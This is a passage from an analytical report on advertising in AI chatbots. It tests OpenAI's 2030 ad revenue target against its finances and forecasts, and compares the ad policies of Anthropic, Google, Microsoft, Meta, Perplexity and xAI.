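The plan also assumes that OpenAI's products will have 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. The newsletter cafetechinenglish, in *OpenAI’s ambitious (and unrealistic?) advertising targets*, pointed out that this would put ChatGPT level with Facebook or Instagram. But more users account for only a small part of the planned increase. Most of it has to come from earning more per person:

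| | Ad revenue per year | Weekly users | Revenue per weekly user |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | $1 billion (run rate) | More than 1 billion | Just under $1 |
| November 2026, before the holidays | $2 billion (run rate) | 1.2 billion | $1.67 |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | $3 billion (run rate) | 1.2 billion | $2.50 |
| 2030 target | $100 billion | 2.75 billion | $36.36 |

From the November rate, OpenAI needs about 2.3 times as many users and about 22 times as much from each of them. (The averages include subscribers and people in countries without ads, so someone who can see ads brings in a little more.)

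At a CPM of $60, earning $36.36 from a user takes about 600 impressions a year, or 12 a week. At $25, it takes about 1,450, or 28 a week. These are averages across all users, including those who open ChatGPT once a week and those in countries where advertisers pay far less than in the United States. In March, most American users saw no ads on a given day. In June, *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) questioned the $100 billion target because prices had fallen that spring. A target this large leaves OpenAI very exposed to another drop in prices.

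Google earned $294.7 billion from ads in 2025, or about $807 million a day. At that rate, it earns OpenAI's $2 billion in two and a half days and matches ChatGPT's Cyber Monday in about 15 minutes. The $100 billion that OpenAI projects for 2030 is about a third of Google's 2025 ad revenue, though eMarketer's *OpenAI projects $2.5 billion in ad revenues this year* suggested it would put OpenAI on a par with Google. Reaching $100 billion would still be an extraordinary result for a business that didn't exist before February.

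Independent forecasts are much lower. eMarketer expects advertisers to spend $5.41 billion on ads in all AI chatbots in the United States in 2030. OpenAI's target is worldwide, so the comparison isn't exact. But even if only 40 percent of OpenAI's targeted ad revenue came from the United States, that share would be more than seven times eMarketer's forecast for the entire American market.

John Battelle (2026), who wrote a history of Google's early years, made a more generous comparison in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. He estimated that OpenAI's ads would earn half a billion dollars in their first full year. After adjusting for inflation, Google earned $169 million in the first year after launching AdWords, and Facebook earned $80 million in its first year of ads in the News Feed. Even if OpenAI's ads then grew as fast as Google's did, they would fall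 $67 billion short of the target in year five.

Battelle's first-year estimate already looks too low. His growth rate applied to a first year of $810 million would give roughly $53 billion in year five, a little over half the target. To reach $53 billion, OpenAI would have to match one of the fastest expansions in the history of advertising.

### Ads beside the rest of OpenAI's business

OpenAI's total revenue stopped growing in the autumn, while its ad revenue continued to rise. The company ended November with annualized revenue of roughly $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below OpenAI's internal expectations. Revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according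 to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

These are the main figures next to the ads:

| OpenAI in late 2026 | Amount | Ads at the $2 billion rate, in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue at the end of November | About $50 billion | 4 percent |
| Shortfall against internal expectations | About $12.5 billion a year | 16 percent |
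| Operating loss in the third quarter | $13.5 billion | A full quarter of ads would bring in $500 million, or just under 4 percent |
| Expected cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 4.4 percent |

The last row makes the ads look more significant than they are, because it compares their recent rate with a whole year of spending. At the November rate, the ads bring in roughly 4 percent of what OpenAI burns over the same period. The $810 million estimate for 2026 is less than 2 percent of the year's expected cash burn, and a little over 2 percent of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for the year, according to EconoTimes.

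The $50 billion calls for caution because OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its run rate, according to Forlini, who adds that companies can base one on a quarter, a month or a single day. Landymore describes a method that combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products. If OpenAI calculates its ad run rate differently from its total run rate, the 4 percent is only approximate.

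Ads had a $1 billion run rate at the end of August and $2 billion by November. If OpenAI's total run rate really was flat from late September to late November, everything other than ads must have been flat or slightly down. But the $50 billion total is rounded, so it wouldn't show a change of a few hundred million dollars.

A source told Fortune that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the 2026 rate of cash burn. That rate will probably rise, though, if the company spends anything like $600 billion on computing by 2030. OpenAI is also having trouble closing a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering both the amount and its target valuation. It now plans to go public in 2027.

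### How much the ads help

OpenAI's supporters can point out that ads don't have to fund the whole company, only bring in more than it costs to serve the people who see them. If a free user costs $3 a year, the November rate of $1.67 per weekly user covers more than half of that, and doubling the rate would make the free plan pay for itself. If a free user costs $10, ads cover only a sixth. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which figure is closer to the actual cost.

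Revenue from ads should also be more profitable than most of OpenAI's other revenue. When a business pays OpenAI to run a model, OpenAI spends more on computing. An ad goes below an answer that OpenAI would have generated anyway, so the extra cost is mostly the ad system, the sales staff and the fees of any partners.

People don't seem to be leaving ChatGPT because of the ads. It grew from nearly 900 million weekly users to 1.2 billion while ads spread to 89 countries. In a Forrester survey cited by eMarketer, 83 percent of online adults said they would keep using free AI answer services that introduced ads. In an Ipsos survey, 63 percent agreed that ads lower trust in AI output, but people can keep using a service they trust less, at least for a while.

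Only 6 percent of people in the Forrester survey said they would switch to a paid plan to avoid ads, but their subscriptions could earn OpenAI more than the ads do. If 1 percent of a billion free users moved to Plus at $20 a month, OpenAI would gain $2.4 billion a year. The real gain is probably much smaller, because survey answers are a poor guide to what people will pay for and Plus is too expensive for many people outside rich countries.

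Advertising money may also be starting to move away from traditional search. Google's shares fell by more than 12 percent on October 29, and Battelle saw the drop as Wall Street recognizing that Google's core business is vulnerable as people turn from search engines to AI answers. If advertisers follow, OpenAI could win some of the money they already spend on search. One day's fall in a share price is weak evidence of where that money will go, though, and Google sells ads beside its own AI answers.

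More evidence supports the skeptical case. Battelle himself argued in September that OpenAI faces a much harder market than Google and Facebook did. When they launched their ad businesses, companies spent only about 5 or 6 percent of their marketing budgets online, and both grew as much of the rest moved online. Online ads now make up more than 70 percent of total spending, and Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple take 63 percent of the online share. OpenAI has to win money from competitors with more data and experience.

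OpenAI also has to persuade advertisers to stay. Kaiser and Schulze's study of online shops found that a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought in well under half as much as one from a Google search ad. Some of the revenue so far comes from companies that are only trying out the ads and may not continue. Part of the growth since August came from expanding to dozens of new countries, which OpenAI can do only once.

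On this evidence, the ads are a promising side business that OpenAI has told investors will become a major part of the company. They can plausibly cover much of the cost of free use within a few years. They can't make up for a stall in subscriptions and business sales, because even the whole 2026 target of $2.5 billion would have covered only three weeks of the year's cash burn. The later targets are large enough to matter to OpenAI's finances. In February the company forecast $280 billion in total revenue for 2030, and the ad target of $100 billion would be more than a third of that.

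Friar told the Axios summit that investors' main concerns included users' trust and OpenAI's ability to make money from people on the free plan, according to iProUP. These concerns conflict, because the quickest way to earn more from free users is to show them more ads, which could reduce their trust. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relayed a report in December that OpenAI wants employees to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of expanding the user base. That change would be awkward for OpenAI, because its principles put trust ahead of revenue and its ad target depends on more than doubling its number of users.

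## How other chatbot companies treat advertising

OpenAI's competitors also spend money on free users, but few have chosen the same kind of advertising. Anthropic refuses ads. Google sells them in AI search but has so far kept them out of its Gemini app. Meta uses people's AI chats to choose ads that appear elsewhere. The dates in the table show how recent the evidence is for each product.

| Product | Where the ads appear | What selects them | What else funds the product |
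|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Nowhere (October 2026) | – | Business customers and subscriptions |
| AI Mode (Google) | Alongside AI answers in search (October 2026) | The search and, for some users, data from connected apps | Google's other ads |
| Gemini app (Google) | Nowhere yet (December 2026) | Clues from several messages, under a plan in a job listing | Google's other ads and subscriptions |
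| Copilot (Microsoft) | Below answers, since 2023 | The conversation | Software and cloud services |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On Facebook and Instagram (policy from December 2025) | AI chats and activity on Meta's apps | Meta's other ads |
| Perplexity | Nowhere, after a trial (February 2026) | Formerly the user's question | Subscriptions |
| Grok (xAI) | In Grok's suggestions, under a plan from August 2025 | The problem the user wants to solve | Subscriptions, ads on X and its parent company, SpaceX |

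### Anthropic's promise

In early February 2026, days before ChatGPT's ads began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude ad-free. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out paid influence on answers and product placements that users didn't ask for. It also rules out sponsored links next to a conversation, roughly what OpenAI was about to introduce.

Anthropic gave the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes such as stress and habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the assistant's answers would give the company an incentive to maximize the time people spend with Claude, although the most useful conversation might be short.

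Anthropic conceded that more transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It wrote that if it needed to revisit its approach, it would be "transparent about our reasons for doing so". In *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat*, EMARKETER took this to mean that Anthropic could still introduce ads later.

Anthropic has kept its promise so far. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October filing for a stock-market listing includes no ad tier or sponsored answers. But Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings for users who ask it to. In its February post, Anthropic doesn't say whether it would take a commission on these, which could give it a financial interest in what people buy even without ads.

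### The Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic advertised its promise during the Super Bowl. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026), it released four commercials on February 4 and planned to show two of them around the game on February 8. The commercials mocked ChatGPT's ads, which did not start until February 9.

In Anthropic's commercials, actors play chatbots that start giving advice and then switch to a sales pitch. Entrepreneur's *Sam Altman Rants About Anthropic's 'Dishonest' and 'Authoritarian' Super Bowl Ads* describes one in which a man asks how to talk to his mother and the chatbot ends up promoting Golden Encounters, a made-up site for dating older women. In another, the chatbot promotes insoles that add height to a man who wants to get fit. The commercials don't name ChatGPT, but their slogan was "Ads are coming to AI, but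 not to Claude" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Altman replied on X the day the commercials came out. He said they were funny and that he had laughed, but called them "clearly dishonest". "We would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them," he added, according to PPC Land. He also called Anthropic "authoritarian". OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote that "real betrayal" is control, not ads.

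Altman also brought up people who can't pay. He accused Anthropic of serving "an expensive product to rich people" and claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States. The quarrel was still news two weeks later, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*, reported on an awkward moment between Altman and Anthropic's chief executive at a summit in India.

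### How the claims compare with ChatGPT's ads

| Claim | How well it has held up |
|---|---|
| Chatbots will work ads into their advice (the commercials) | This doesn't describe ChatGPT's ads, which are labeled and separate from the answers |
| OpenAI would never run ads like that (Altman) | True so far, though Sponsored Agents come closer |
| Ads are coming to AI, but not to Claude (the commercials) | True of Claude, but Copilot had carried ads since 2023 |
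| Advertising incentives tend to expand over time (Anthropic's post) | Consistent with ChatGPT's first ten months |
| Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people (Altman) | Exaggerated, because Claude has a free plan |
| More Texans use ChatGPT free than Americans use Claude (Altman) | Doubtful for 2026 as a whole |

Altman was right that the commercials misrepresented OpenAI's design. Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* pointed out that OpenAI had already said its ads would be separate from answers and clearly labeled. The Golden Encounters ad would also break OpenAI's current rules, which prohibit ads for dating services and any ads in conversations about relationship trouble. The insoles are a more realistic example, since an ad for them could probably appear in a labeled box below an answer about fitness.

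Anthropic's written argument was much better than its commercials. The argument applied to ads kept separate from answers, and in it Anthropic predicted that limits on advertising would loosen over time. OpenAI has since allowed ads in more kinds of conversation and begun testing sponsored chatbots. A Sponsored Agent makes a sales pitch in a chat, as in the commercials, but only after the user clicks a labeled ad.

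A rough check casts doubt on Altman's claim about Texas. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 30 percent of US internet users would use ChatGPT weekly in 2026 and 5.4 percent would use Claude. Texas has about 9 percent of the country's population. If Texans use ChatGPT at the national rate, Texan ChatGPT users, including those who pay, make up about 2.7 percent of US internet users, which is half of Claude's share. Altman may still have been right in February, when Claude probably had fewer users, or he may have been counting differently.

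His broader point about access is stronger, because ChatGPT serves far more people who pay nothing. But it had nearly 900 million weekly users before it showed any ads, so ads didn't create that access. They may help OpenAI maintain free access or raise its limits. Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* lists Claude's plans for individuals as Free, Pro, Max and Ultra, with no equivalent of ChatGPT Go between Free and Pro. In February, Anthropic said only that it might consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices.

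Both companies were also protecting their businesses. Anthropic sells subscriptions to people who might otherwise use ChatGPT, so it gains if they distrust ads there. OpenAI would soon ask advertisers for about $200,000 each and didn't want the public to picture its ads as a chatbot interrupting a man's questions about his mother.

### Google's AI search and the Gemini app

Google treats its two main AI products differently. AI Mode, a part of Google Search that answers questions in a conversation, has ads. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported in October that Google was expanding these ads to ten more countries, including India, Canada and Australia. In the United States, ads can now also appear when people ask follow-up questions. Google has promised to label the ads clearly.

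Google can draw on much more personal data than OpenAI. It changed its privacy policy in October so that information from Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape the ads in AI Mode for users who have connected those services, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026). A hotel booking in someone's email could in principle affect which ads they see.

Google has also built a product similar to Sponsored Agents, called Business Agent for Leads. It puts a company's chatbot inside an ad, so a student comparing universities, for example, can ask questions instead of filling out a form.

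The Gemini app, Google's direct competitor to ChatGPT, still had no ads in early December 2026, but Google's position has softened. In December 2025 Google's head of ads, Dan Taylor, denied a report that the company was planning to add them. He wrote that the app had no ads and that there were "no current plans to change that", according to PPC Land. By April 2026 another executive, Philipp Schindler, was open to ads in the app and suggested that formats from AI Mode could work there.

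Google is hiring an engineering director to build ads for Gemini, according to Horne (2026), *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*. The director's team would combine clues from several messages to tell when a user might want to buy something. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found the listing and contacted Google, which then changed "GeminiApp Ads" in the job title to "GeminiApp Monetization" but left the description unchanged. The listing doesn't commit Google to launching ads, and Google hasn't said whether subscribers would see them.

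Internal notes published by the US Department of Justice help explain why Google has been willing to wait. They record three possibilities: Search keeps its traffic, loses it to Gemini, or loses it to ChatGPT. The speaker considered the last the worst and so favored supporting Gemini even at Search's expense. At least one person in the discussion wanted ads in Gemini as soon as possible.

### Microsoft, Meta, Perplexity and xAI

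Microsoft's Copilot chatbot has shown sponsored listings below its answers since 2023, according to EMARKETER's *Google’s eyes long-rumored Gemini ad debut*. OpenAI chose the same layout almost three years later. Microsoft told EMARKETER that the click-through rate in Copilot was 153 percent higher than for ads in traditional search. If 1 percent of people clicked a search ad, for example, about 2.5 percent would click one in Copilot. But Microsoft sells these ads, and the comparison could be misleading if Copilot shows them mainly to people who are already close to buying.

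Meta uses AI conversations to support its existing ad business. It announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with Meta AI to choose ads and other content on its apps. Someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking might later see an ad for boots on Instagram. Meta said it wouldn't use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics for this. It left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the initial rollout.

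Meta keeps ads out of the chat, but this makes it harder for users to notice when a chat has influenced an ad. Someone who asks ChatGPT about fences and gets an ad for cedar panels can guess why, but someone who sees an ad for boots on Instagram two days after a chat with Meta AI may not connect the two.

Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads and then dropped them. In November 2024 it began testing sponsored follow-up questions next to its answers. Brands paid for the questions, but Perplexity's system wrote the replies. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Perplexity was phasing out ads because it worried they would make people doubt its answers. The ads had brought in very little money, so Perplexity gave up far less revenue than OpenAI would by doing the same.

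xAI's plan is the closest to what Anthropic's commercials depicted. In August 2025 its founder, Elon Musk, told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from the company's chatbot, Grok, and that the money would help pay for expensive chips. He thought the ideal time to advertise a product was when a user was trying to solve the problem it addressed. Whether that would bias Grok's advice depends on how xAI separates and labels the paid suggestions.

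### Who can afford to do without ads

Anthropic can refuse ads because most of its money comes from companies, which account for 80 percent of its business, according to EMARKETER. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its consumer audience is much smaller than ChatGPT's. The analyst Nate Elliott said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform".

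By a rough estimate, Anthropic's promise not to run ads costs it little. Based on EMARKETER's forecasts, Claude's weekly audience in the United States is 18 percent of ChatGPT's. If Anthropic earned 18 percent of OpenAI's $2 billion ad run rate, it would make about $360 million a year, or roughly half a percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. By comparison, ads make up about 4 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

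Anthropic's promise is easier to believe because breaking it would bring in little money, but that also makes it weaker evidence of principle. A better test would come if Claude attracted hundreds of millions of free users or if business sales fell. Anthropic has about $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count, so a long slump in sales would put it under pressure to find other revenue.

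Anthropic and OpenAI each have about $130 billion in cash. But Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion over the year. OpenAI therefore has more reason to seek income from its free users, who also outnumber Anthropic's.

Google shows that a company with a huge free audience doesn't have to put ads in its chatbot right away. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Google could fund the app from the rest of its business, while OpenAI has no older ad business to pay for ChatGPT. Google also sells subscriptions, including a $5 plan that lost access to its stronger Pro models in November (Bhatia, 2026, *Google's $5 AI plan is getting a major downgrade starting November 13*).

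Advertising also indirectly supports Anthropic, whose chatbot has no ads. Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest ad businesses, have invested in the company and supply much of its computing power.

### Whether ads made people switch

There is little evidence that many people left ChatGPT because of its ads. The best evidence of any movement comes from the week of the Super Bowl, when Claude's daily users rose 11 percent after the game, compared with 2.7 percent for ChatGPT and 1.4 percent for Gemini, according to data from the bank BNP Paribas reported by CNBC.

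Those figures probably measure the effect of the commercials more than that of ChatGPT's ads, which had just started and which few people had seen. They also don't show that anyone left ChatGPT, since people can use two chatbots, and ChatGPT's audience grew that week. Claude had a larger surge at the end of February, but that followed a dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon.

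ChatGPT's growth during 2026 doesn't settle the question, because totals don't show who left or why. The surveys that found most people willing to put up with ads don't settle it either, because people don't always do what they say in surveys.

OpenAI's gradual rollout would allow a better test. Researchers could check whether use of Claude or Gemini rose more in each country once ads appeared there than in similar countries that didn't have them yet. Kaiser and Schulze used the spread of ads across countries to study visits to online shops, but no published study appears to have used it to study switching between chatbots.
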